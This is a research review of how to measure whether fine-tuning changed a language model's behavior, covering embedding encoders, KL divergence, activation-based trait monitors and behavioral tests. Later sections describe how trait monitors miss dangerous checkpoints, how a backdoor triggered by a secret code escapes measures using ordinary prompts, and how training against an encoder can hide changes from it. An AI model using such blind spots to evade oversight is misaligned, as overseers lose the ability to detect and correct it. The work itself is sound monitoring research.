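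These triplets are a hard test because GPT-4o kept most of the wording when it reversed the opinion. A fine-tuned model that changes sides would normally write new arguments, which would move the text's embedding further. But two versions of one model share a style whichever side they take, so the link between stance and vocabulary that helps with human authors may be weaker.

### Negation

A single word can reverse a piece of advice, yet negating a sentence can change its embedding less than paraphrasing it does. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. One first sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave it a similarity of 0.82 with a close paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. In cosine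 distance (one minus similarity), the paraphrase is three times as far from the original as the negation is.

When people had rated the two sentences of a pair as very different, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the encoders. This is not a serious failure by itself, since a sentence and its negation share a subject. But the negation was also closer in 51.57% of cases when people had rated the pair roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), and in almost a quarter of cases when they had rated it above 0.8.

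Cao notes that the usual rating scale for similarity is mainly about topic and shared details, and doesn't mention negation. This makes sense for search, because a text denying that a horse is white is a good result for someone who wants to know the horse's color. But it is dangerous when measuring drift, because the embedding may hardly change if a model that used to write that patients should not take two medicines together now writes that they should. Cao tested single sentences, and one missing "not" would probably have even less effect in a 300-word answer.

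### Why raw similarities need two baselines

Answers to one prompt share a subject and usually a format, so their embeddings tend to be very similar even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues (2025) treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign that language models converge on the same ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that work with the same encoder and found a median similarity of about 0.11 between responses to different prompts. Responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted them by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program sorted their embeddings. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8.

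A tester who compares two versions of a model prompt by prompt will therefore see only a narrow range of values. Even a slight-looking fall from 0.86 to 0.78 covers half the distance to 0.70, where the answers typically express different ideas.

The upper end of the band also needs a baseline. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) sampled 23 open models 50 times on each of 390 prompts in 13 languages. With this encoder, two answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.857, so a similarity of 0.86 between a reference model and its fine-tuned version could mean that nothing has changed.

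The normalized similarity of 0.91 that Qiu and colleagues obtained has a baseline at both ends, but its lower one consists of random pairs from all prompts. If the lower baseline were instead two different ideas about the same prompt, roughly 0.29 apart by Schaeffer and colleagues' figures, their distances of 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models would give

$$N=\frac{0.290-0.176}{0.290-0.101}\approx0.60$$

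The two studies used different prompts, so 0.60 is only an illustration. Using it would change the description from "almost as similar as two answers from one model" to "a little over halfway".

Similarity thresholds don't carry over between encoders either. In Cao's data, sentence pairs that people rated very different mostly had similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but with the E5 encoders they fell between 0.6 and 1. A rule that flags any similarity below 0.8 would flag far more pairs with some encoders than with others.

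### Length and truncation

An encoder turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed size, often by averaging the vectors for individual tokens. If fine-tuning changes one sentence in a five-sentence answer, about a fifth of that average changes, compared with about a twenty-fifth in a 25-sentence answer. These proportions are approximate because each token's vector also depends on its context. Still, omitting a warning will generally move the embedding of a long answer less than that of a short one, even though the danger to the reader is the same.

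Length can also affect how varied a model's answers appear. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on math, coding, sentence completion and stories. The tuned versions generally wrote more, and longer responses generally had embeddings that were closer together. A fine-tune that only makes answers longer might therefore seem to make them less varied.

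Response length sometimes matters little. Davey and colleagues studied the homogenization gap, their term for how much more similar two answers from one model are than two answers from different people. The models wrote 2,337 characters on average and the people 585, so length might have explained the gap. But cutting every response to its first 500 characters reduced the gap only from 0.143 to 0.134, as measured with the encoder BGE-M3. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that this control is crude. It shortened 80% of the models' responses but only 38% of the human ones, so it often compared the opening of a model's answer with a complete human one.

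Truncation can also happen by accident. Every encoder has a maximum input length, often 512 tokens in older ones, and the software may discard the rest without warning. Suppose a model puts its safety advice at the end of a 700-token answer and fine-tuning removes that advice. If the first 512 tokens are the same, the encoder receives two identical texts and the measured drift is zero. Davey and colleagues chose two encoders that could encode their longest response without truncating it. A tester without such an encoder can split each answer and embed the pieces separately.

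### Instruction prefixes

Many encoders expect a short instruction before the text, such as "query:" or "passage:". This prefix is part of the input, so it changes the vector. Cheng and colleagues embedded the same responses twice with one encoder, ModernBERT, first with a prefix meant for documents in a search system and then with one meant for clustering. They estimated how much less varied the tuned models' responses were, holding length and uncertainty per token fixed. The coefficient was −0.325 with the search prefix and −0.149 with the clustering prefix, so changing only the prefix cut the estimated effect of fine-tuning by more than half.

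Some encoders are less sensitive to the prompt. On Blair and colleagues' natural data, Stella scored 52.8% with its sentence-similarity prompt and 49.4% with its web-search prompt. A Qwen2-based encoder scored 53.8% with both instructions they tried.

To measure drift, both models' responses need the same embedding prefix. If a tester embeds the reference model's responses as queries and the fine-tuned model's as passages, even identical texts get different vectors. Comparing the reference model with itself reveals this mistake only if half of its responses are embedded with the query prefix and the other half with the passage prefix.

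### Encoders related to the tested models

Developers now build many encoders from language models, so an encoder may come from the same model family as the versions it is used to compare. This could bias the measurement, even though an encoder doesn't choose a winner as a model judge does. The encoder may have learned finer distinctions among texts that resemble its family's output, which would exaggerate drift in that family, or it may place all such texts close together, which would hide the drift.

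There is little direct evidence of either. Davey and colleagues tested Qwen3 models and included one related encoder, Qwen3-Embedding. The average homogenization gap with this encoder was 0.200, the same as with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Across the 299 combinations of model and language, its results had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those from OpenAI's encoder. For BGE-M3, which is unrelated to any of the tested models, the correlation was 0.92. A large distortion limited to Qwen models would probably have lowered Qwen3-Embedding's correlation, but a small one could easily go unnoticed.

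To test this directly, one could embed the same responses with two encoders, one related to a model family in the comparison and one unrelated, and check whether switching encoders changes that family's measured drift more than the other families'. Until someone has done this, choosing an unrelated encoder is an easy precaution.

### How much the choice of encoder matters

Davey and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the choice of encoder matters little. They embedded all 448,500 responses with three encoders and found a positive homogenization gap in all 13 languages with each one. The gap had the same sign with BGE-M3 as with OpenAI's encoder in 98.3% of the 299 combinations. The average gap was smaller with BGE-M3 (0.143, compared with 0.200 for OpenAI's encoder), mainly because BGE-M3 placed the human answers closer together.

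The ranking of languages was less stable. Basque had the smallest gap with every encoder, but for the other twelve languages the rank correlations between encoders ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. A tester using two good encoders could therefore get different results for which language a fine-tuned model had drifted in most.

Cheng and colleagues' main result shows how much a published number can depend on the encoder. They measured how steeply the variety of a model's responses rises with its uncertainty about each token. Fine-tuning made this slope steeper in every test.

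| Measure of variety | Slope, base models | Slope, tuned models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, search prefix | 0.688 | 2.011 | 2.92 |
| ModernBERT, clustering prefix | 0.515 | 1.621 | 3.15 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.295 | 1.356 | 4.60 |
| Model judge, no embeddings | 0.659 | 1.104 | 1.68 |

Cheng and colleagues report in their abstract that fine-tuning nearly triples the strength of this relationship. If they had used E5-Mistral for the main analysis, the strength would have more than quadrupled. For the last row, a model judge compared 24 responses to each prompt in pairs, and they measured variety from the groups of equivalent answers. By this measure, the strength increases by only about two thirds. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it uses a somewhat different regression and an earlier set of responses. Still, the direction of the effect is much more reliable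 than its reported size.

### Why several encoders can be wrong together

Agreement among encoders is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train them on similar data for similar tasks. On the hard triplets, BGE was right 6.3% of the time and all-mpnet-base 8.2%, so both were wrong on at least 100 − 6.3 − 8.2 = 85.5% of them. A majority vote among these two and e5-large-v2 would therefore also be wrong on at least 85.5%.

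A check that uses no embeddings can rule out errors that all encoders share. Davey and colleagues divided the number of four-character sequences that two answers share by the number that appear in either. The homogenization gap was again positive in all 13 languages, so it can't be a product of learned embeddings. But the correlation with the results from OpenAI's encoder was lower, at 0.71. With Basque left out, the ranking of languages did not correlate significantly with the encoders' rankings (0.38). The encoders may share a bias about languages, perhaps from training mostly on English. The character count also has flaws, since four characters carry much more meaning in Chinese than in Spanish.

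Comparing four-character sequences doesn't detect stance either. "Legal" contains "lega" and "egal", and "illegal" contains both of these plus "ille" and "lleg", so the two words share two of four distinct sequences, for a similarity of 0.5. "Legal" and "permitted" share none, for a similarity of 0. To check whether an embedding measure has missed a change of position, a tester needs a method that detects positions, such as having people or a model judge label which side each answer takes.

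Labels of this kind can correct an embedding result. Jiang and colleagues had reported that models' metaphors about time form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues took 2,150 responses from Jiang and colleagues and had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in 3.3%, and the rest used many other comparisons.

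In another experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective number of dimensions spanned by the embeddings of their metaphors rose from 43.7 to 120.2. When a labeling model sorted the same responses by idea, they contained the equivalent of 4.0 equally common ideas, up from 3.3, which was not a significant increase. The embeddings alone would have suggested a much larger gain in originality. However, the count of ideas is also imperfect, because the share of responses that the labeling model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

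### Retraining the encoder on hard triplets

Blair and colleagues also tried to repair the encoders. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write opinions on about 2,000 political and social issues and GPT-4o turn those opinions into new triplets. They then trained each encoder to place the match closer to the original statement and the distractor further away. 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one graphics card were enough to train sentence-T5-XL.

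They also prove why such triplets should help. Suppose a scoring rule counts the preference part of the margin in full and multiplies the nuisance part by a weight $\lambda$, which is 1 for ordinary cosine similarity. The average training loss is

$$R(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1+e^{-\Delta_S-\lambda\Delta_N}\big)\big]$$

In hard triplets the nuisance part favors the distractor, so $\Delta_N$ is negative on average for any value of the preference part. $R(\lambda)$ therefore slopes upward at $\lambda=0$ and, because it is convex, keeps rising up to $\lambda=1$. Any weight in $[0,1)$ thus gives a lower loss than cosine similarity.

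The upward slope at zero also means that a slightly negative weight would lower the loss further. An encoder trained for too long would start to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. Blair and colleagues therefore stop the training early.

On the hard triplets, sentence-T5-XL and e5-large-v2 rose to about 80%, while BGE and all-mpnet-base stayed well below 50%. On natural data, sentence-T5-XL improved from 65.2% to 68.6%. Sentence-T5-XL still scored 80.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training rewrites instead of GPT-4o. This suggests that the encoder had not just learned GPT-4o's style, which was a concern because the same procedure generated the training and test triplets.

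Measuring drift depends on the size of the distances, not just their ranking. In the example about religion and politics, the retrained encoder correctly ranks the match above the distractor, with similarities of 0.81 and 0.79. But the cosine distances are then 0.19 for the rephrased opinion and 0.21 for the reversed one, which would still look like the same amount of change in a drift report.

### Learning a projection from votes

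Blair and colleagues' other remedy adds a linear map to the unchanged encoder. The map reduces each embedding to 20 numbers and is trained on participants' votes on one topic to place people's own texts close to the statements they approve of. With this map, sentence-T5-XL ranked 77.6% of the natural triplets and 81.1% of the hard ones correctly, although the map was trained without any hard triplets. About 50 labeled comparisons per topic were enough to match the retrained encoder on natural data. Combining the two remedies raised the score on hard triplets to 87.4%.

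The projection separates the two rewrites in the example much more clearly, with similarities of 0.99 for the match and −0.74 for the distractor. A drift measure in this space would show a large change for the reversal and almost none for the rephrasing.

To see whether similarity also reflects how strongly people agree, Blair and colleagues compared it with ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The rank correlations in three surveys were as follows.

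| Survey | Original encoder | Retrained encoder | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first group | 0.436 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Abortion, second group | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.721 |
| Chatbot personalization | 0.254 | 0.385 | 0.331 |

Both remedies bring distances closer to people's judgments, but even the best correlation leaves room for large errors on individual texts.

The projection's main drawback is that it covers only the disagreements found in the votes. A projection learned from opinions on abortion may be useless for detecting that a model has stopped mentioning a drug's side effects. Testers often choose embeddings so that they don't have to name the behavior in advance, and the projection removes that advantage. The retrained encoder is more general, but it was also trained only on opinions about public issues.

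Cao proposes a similar remedy for negation, which keeps the encoder but gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. The ordinary weights remain available for other tasks. Cao reports significant improvements on both simple and complex negation tests. Testers should check any such encoder on their own material, because an encoder designed to capture a distinction may not do so better than an ordinary one. On Blair and colleagues' natural data, a published encoder designed to distinguish stance scored 58.5%, less than the unmodified sentence-T5-XL.

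### Planting changes of known size

Making known changes to a set of texts can show what a drift measure responds to. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) do this for 21 measures of how varied a collection is in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They build series of 10,000-item datasets and change one property per series, in five steps: the number of topics, how evenly the texts are spread over them, or how different the topics are from one another. One version uses simulated vectors, which removes any influence of an encoder, and another uses real texts sorted by Wikipedia topic. A good measure should move in the right direction at each step.

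The average distance between pairs, the most common measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph entropy, computed from a network built over the embeddings, did best overall. The measures did worse on real text than on simulated vectors, and they had the most trouble detecting differences between topics. They describe the variety within one collection, so the ranking doesn't show which distance between two models is best, but the same testing method transfers easily to those distances.

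To calibrate a drift score, a tester could have a language model reverse the position in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the reference model's responses, changing as little else as possible. In a second copy, the same shares would be reworded without changing their positions. Plotting each altered set's drift from the original against the share altered gives one curve for reversals and one for rewording, which show how much of each kind of change a given score represents. Someone has to check the rewrites first, because if one reversal in ten fails, an intended change of 20% is really 18%.

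The similarities from sentence-T5-XL show what such curves might look like. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of $c$ corresponds to a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, which is 0.51 for the distractor and 0.60 for the match. If the reference model always gave the original statement, replacing a share of its answers with the distractor or the match would move the average embedding by that share times the distance. A measured shift of 0.06 could then mean that 12% of the answers reversed their position or that 10% got new wording. If a tester's own curves lie this close together, the tester can't tell from the score which change occurred and needs stance labels or another encoder.

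### When the encoder is part of the training

An encoder that passes these tests can still become unreliable as a check if the developer also uses it in training. Suppose fine-tuning penalizes responses whose embeddings are far from those of the reference model's responses. Training then favors changes that barely affect the embeddings. The hard triplets suggest that these could include responses that keep the same phrases but reach the opposite conclusion. A low drift score from that encoder would show that the penalty worked, but the model's behavior could still have changed.

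Using another encoder only partly solves the problem, because it may miss the same changes. Labels from people or a model judge are safer, provided that neither helped train the model being measured.

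## What several measures say about the same fine-tuned models

Checking an encoder against stance labels means applying two measures to the same responses. Several research groups have done something similar with whole models, comparing token probabilities, activations, embeddings and scored behavior. Two measures can give different sizes for the same change, though this may only reflect different units. They can also rank models differently, which is more serious for a developer choosing between two models. They can even give opposite directions, when one shows a model returning to its old behavior while the other shows it still moving away.

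### Which measure predicts lost skills

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure of change that predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. Testing many candidates on language models would have taken too much compute, so they did most of the comparison on a tiny network that classifies images.

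The network first learned to classify clothing and some handwritten digits. Fine-tuning then used only digits, and it counted any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit as correct for an odd one. A network could therefore be perfectly accurate in many ways. If it switches from labeling an image 4 to labeling it 0, its accuracy stays the same but its output distribution changes a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

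The table shows how well each measure of change predicted forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for. The last column, √(1 − R²), is the curve's typical error as a fraction of the typical error from always predicting the average.

| Measure of change | R² | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Total variation | 0.80 | 0.45 |
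| Change in activations | about 0.55 | about 0.67 |
| Change in weights (several formulas) | 0.34 to 0.58 | 0.81 to 0.65 |

So a network's weights and activations could change a lot without much forgetting. Even total variation, which is computed from the same probabilities as KL, was clearly worse than KL at predicting forgetting.

Two further experiments suggest that KL does more than correlate with forgetting. The task is simple enough to calculate which perfectly accurate labeling is closest in KL to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning normally causes less. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance of accuracy and forgetting. The training method seems to affect forgetting mainly through the distribution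 it produces. Reinforcement learning usually keeps the model close to the original because it trains on answers the model already gives, whereas supervised labels can move the model toward any distribution.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, which leaves a typical error of 0.54 on the scale above. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

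In this study, KL predicts lost skill. The benchmarks mostly test common sense, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, comes close to testing values. A model that kept all these abilities but began to flatter its users would count as having forgotten nothing. The high R² is therefore no reason to expect KL to rank models by how much their values changed.

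### Large changes in unimportant places

Changes inside a model may predict forgetting poorly because many of them happen in places that have little effect on its output. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured the KL between the old and new attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. To estimate which connections the fine-tuned model relies on, they masked the key information in the input and approximated how the resulting change in each connection's signal would affect the answer.

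The layers that changed most were mostly not the ones with the most important components. To check the estimates, Li and colleagues replaced the signals in the connections they had identified. Performance fell far more than when they replaced the signals in the same number of random connections.

The size of the internal change also varied greatly between models. The average KL of the attention patterns was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but 0 to 1 in the larger Llama-2-7B, although both learned the same tasks. The tasks all test skill, so the study doesn't show where changes in values occur. But it gives testers good reason to look for a particular kind of internal change rather than add up every kind.

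### How to compute a trait direction

A trait direction picks out one kind of internal change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses the following recipe.

1. Write five system prompts that express a trait and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one prompt describes a safe, responsible AI and another an AI without safety constraints. Combine each prompt with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 inputs on each side.
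2. Run the reference model on these inputs. At one chosen layer, record the activation vector at the last token before the reply.
3. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, and scale the result to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}$$

4. Run both versions of the model on 115 neutral prompts and average the activations of each. The shift along the trait direction is

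$$\Delta s=(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{ref}})\cdot d$$

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the averages in step 3 are (4, 3) and (0, 0). Their difference has length 5, so the trait direction is (0.8, 0.6). If fine-tuning moves the average activation by (3, −4), a distance of 5, the trait reading doesn't change, because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A move of (0.8, 0.6) has a length of only 1 but raises the reading by 1.

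Elcock and colleagues use the two averages differently. They recompute both in the fine-tuned model and report how far apart they are, compared with the reference model:

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}}-\mu_{\text{neg}}\rVert_{\text{new}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}}-\mu_{\text{neg}}\rVert_{\text{ref}}}$$

A ratio of 0.87 means that examples with and without the trait are 13% closer together on average after fine-tuning. The ratio doesn't measure movement along the direction. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the ratio stays at 1 however far the reading moves. If it pulls both groups toward their midpoint, the ratio falls, but the reading on neutral prompts may not change.

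### Same ranking, unclear direction

Elcock and colleagues' 60 alignment scores cover 15 kinds of behavior, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking, in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares SFT with RLVR on the same tasks. A score counts as equivalent if a statistical test shows that it changed by less than 5 percentage points.

| Method | Average change, ignoring sign | Shifted | Equivalent | Undecided |
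|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.96 points | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| RLVR | 1.53 points | 3 | 47 | 10 |

A signed average could have hidden this difference, because the gains and losses after SFT nearly cancel. All three shifts after RLVR occurred in Llama-3.1-8B. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it invented facts more often.

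Elcock and colleagues also repeated SFT on two of the models with a penalty on KL from the reference model, which measures change in token probabilities. The weakest penalty lowered the average drift from 4.68 to 4.26 points but didn't reduce the number of shifted scores, which went from 32 to 33 out of 112. Stronger penalties lowered the drift to 3.80 and then 2.29 points, and the number of shifted scores to 27 and then 13. The penalty also undid some of the improvements from SFT, because it limits good and bad changes alike.

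The internal measure ranks the methods in the same order. SFT moved several pairs of averages closer together, RLVR left them almost unchanged, and SFT with the KL penalty was in between. For one model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 with the weakest penalty to 0.92 with stronger ones.

Across checkpoints, changes in the ratio also correlated with changes in behavior, but the signs were mixed. (Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction or shutdown, and coordination is a preference for working with other AI systems.)

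| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

Elcock and colleagues suggest that some directions may represent the absence of a behavior, or that some scores are reversed. In either case, a tester who knows only that two averages have moved closer together can't tell whether the behavior improved. The tester first has to find out, for each concept, whether the relationship is positive or negative.

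These correlations may also exaggerate how well activations predict what users see. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, and there was only one run per combination of model, method and dataset. For every concept except refusal, the behavior score comes from the probabilities the model gives fixed answers, such as A or B. The model computes these probabilities from its activations, so the two measures are closely related to begin with. The correlation for refusal is more convincing because it uses replies the models wrote.

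The measures differ most clearly in how they show a model changing over time. During SFT, the activations moved further from those of the reference model at every checkpoint, but some behaviors, including sycophancy, changed early and then partly recovered. A model may be able to give its old answers again without returning to its old internal state. Other behaviors kept getting worse. During one model's training on mathematics, its instruction-following score fell to 7.39 points below the starting level at the first checkpoint and 11.83 points below at the last.

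### A changed model that passes its test

Kaplan found a larger disagreement between activations and behavior in the models trained on medical advice. The activation measurements use the trait-space study's published code, and the behavioral test counts how often a model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. The table gives each result for Qwen3.5-9B as a shift from the control trained on correct answers, expressed as a percentage of the fully harmful model's shift.

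| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |
| Behavior with reasoning off | 11 | 35 | 71 | 84 | 100 |
| Behavior with reasoning on | 0 | 7 | 10 | 72 | 100 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers passes the behavioral test, even though its internal reading has moved most of the way. The full shift is also smaller with reasoning on (12.1 points) than with it off (42.9 points).

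A second scoring method, in which a model judge rated the same replies from 1 to 7, also didn't detect the change. The ratings for this model and the control differed by only 0.02. The two methods agreed because both scored the replies, which showed little of the change.

The internal readings come from the prompt, before any reasoning, so Kaplan treats them as a measure of what the model has learned, not as a prediction of what it will say after thinking. The two differed after only a little reasoning. At 75% harmful answers, the behavioral drift fell from 20.9 points without reasoning to 4.7 after 256 tokens of it. In a separate run, filling the same number of tokens with dots or a repeated sentence seemed to reduce the drift from 23 points to 15, though this result is less certain.

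Fewer than 2% of replies had an aligned answer after reasoning that Kaplan's classifier scored as misaligned, so the model wasn't planning to misbehave and then covering it up. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect again.

Kaplan reports that the two kinds of measure agree for Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before it answers. They move in the same direction, but at different rates. At 75% harmful answers, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while the behavioral drift had reached 61% (18.6 of 30.6 points).

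The choice of behavior can also change which model seems to have drifted more. With reasoning on, the judge lowered Qwen's self-interest score by 0.60 after harmful medical training and by 0.44 after training on risky financial advice. For accepting human oversight, the falls were 0.05 and 0.71, so the order reversed. (Kaplan cautions that the oversight results with reasoning on aren't robust.)

When Kaplan trained two models on the same data with different random seeds, their internal power-seeking readings differed by 16% of the full shift, and their confidence readings by 22%. Changing the sample of test prompts moved the readings by only 1–3%. Error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts would therefore be much too narrow. The 20% power-seeking reading for the model trained on 25% harmful answers is only slightly larger than the 16% difference between the two training runs.

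### Readings that move under harmless training

A bigger problem is that trait readings also move when the training data is harmless. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking reading about two thirds as far from the untouched model as the fully harmful fine-tune did. By this measure, the harmful content accounts for about a third of the apparent move toward power-seeking, and training on good advice accounts for the rest. But the model trained on good advice did not become more self-interested. With reasoning on, it declined unneeded resources in 96.6% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the untouched model.

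The harmless fine-tune also refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the untouched model when reasoning was off. This might explain part of its power-seeking reading. In the trait-space study, the directions for desirable traits pointed partly away from those for undesirable ones in every model, so a fall in harmlessness could register as a rise in power-seeking. A trait direction is named for the prompts that produced it, and a shift along it doesn't reliably show that the named trait has changed.

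A matched control makes such readings easier to interpret. *Trait-space Monitoring* paired 1,000 prompts about extreme sports with dangerous answers and with harmless ones, then fine-tuned four models separately on each set, using three random seeds and the same settings throughout. A judge rated 7.4–26.4% of answers to unrelated questions as misaligned after training on the dangerous set, and 0–0.46% after training on the harmless one.

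The total shift across the seven trait directions separated harmless from dangerous training much less clearly. The shift after harmless training was 72% as large as the shift after dangerous training for Llama, and 65% as large for Qwen. The pattern of the seven readings was more informative than their total. When a program used all seven to predict the rate of misaligned answers, its predicted rate for the harmless models was 21% of its predicted rate for the dangerous models for Llama, and 39% for Qwen.

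### Predicting misbehavior from activations

The trait-space researchers propose this program as the monitor. They fitted one for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four training datasets to learn how the seven readings relate to the judged rate of misaligned answers. They then tested the monitors on checkpoints from three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 checkpoints.

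The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, all 5 from training runs that later became dangerous. The researchers also fitted monitors to other measures of internal change.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
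| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of the trait readings | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Seven directions for style and tone, such as formality and humor, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. So it matters which traits are measured, as well as how many. Distance along the main axis isn't enough on its own. Two Llama models had moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

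Total weight change was a poor predictor here, as it was in the study of forgetting. This comparison didn't include KL from the reference model, the best predictor of forgetting, so we can't tell from either study whether KL predicts changes in values as well as it predicts forgetting.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. It found that a single "toxic persona" feature can predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. The persona direction in the table is a different measure. It flagged nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones.

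The trait monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the judged behavior crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It mainly saves money, because a developer can run the full behavioral tests only when the monitor raises an alarm.

This measure agrees closely with behavior partly because the researchers fitted it to judged behavior. They fitted it on LoRA fine-tunes, and when they applied the measure to models whose weights had all been trained, it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. On the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, a monitor fitted to smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it lowered the miss rate to 16.4%.

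The monitor needs calibration data with enough dangerous examples. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data left out three sets of harmful advice, and 68.0% when the data also left out the dangerous extreme-sports examples. It didn't work reliably on models that were misaligned before the training began. Calibrating on models that answer directly also doesn't resolve the problem Kaplan found, because a reading taken before a model reasons may not match its final answer.

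### When every measure uses the wrong prompts

Several measures can all show no change because they use the same prompts. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to bring up a particular topic, such as professional basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. On messages without the right code, the training penalized any KL divergence from the original model. Measures that use only ordinary prompts will mostly miss this kind of backdoor.

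Goel and colleagues tried to identify the topic from the weights instead. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. A model judge then scored each guess from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking what topic the model was trained on | 1.21 |
| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
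| Guessing from 20 questions that include the code | 4.73 |
| Using the adapter | 4.76 |

A separate AI agent that could send up to 100 queries of its own to the original and fine-tuned models also did poorly without the code.

The adapter works only for the kind of change it was trained on. When the task was to summarize news stories that a model had learned, the adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25, barely better than the 1.00 from asking the model directly. Mentioning basketball is not a change in values, but someone could hide a harmful behavior in the same way.

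### Where embeddings and judges agree

Embeddings and model judges can agree well when the question is whether a model's responses contain new ideas. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, compared ways to make a model more creative without changing its weights. Their own method, SEPO, chooses ten system prompts that lead to different kinds of response and uses one at random each time. One of their scores, novelty, is effectively a drift measure, since it is the distance from a response $y$ to the closest of several responses from the unmodified setup:

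$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\min_{y_{\text{ref}}} d(y,y_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Chen and colleagues measured the novelty of responses and their diversity, meaning how much they differ from one another, using embeddings, short word sequences and a model judge. SEPO generally scored well above ordinary sampling on all three measures. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, averaged over four tasks and three models, novelty rose from 1.00 to 3.34 and diversity from 1.92 to 3.43. They also report that the token-level divergence they use to choose the prompts correlates strongly with their diversity and novelty scores, so the measures based on token probabilities, embeddings and judgments agree.

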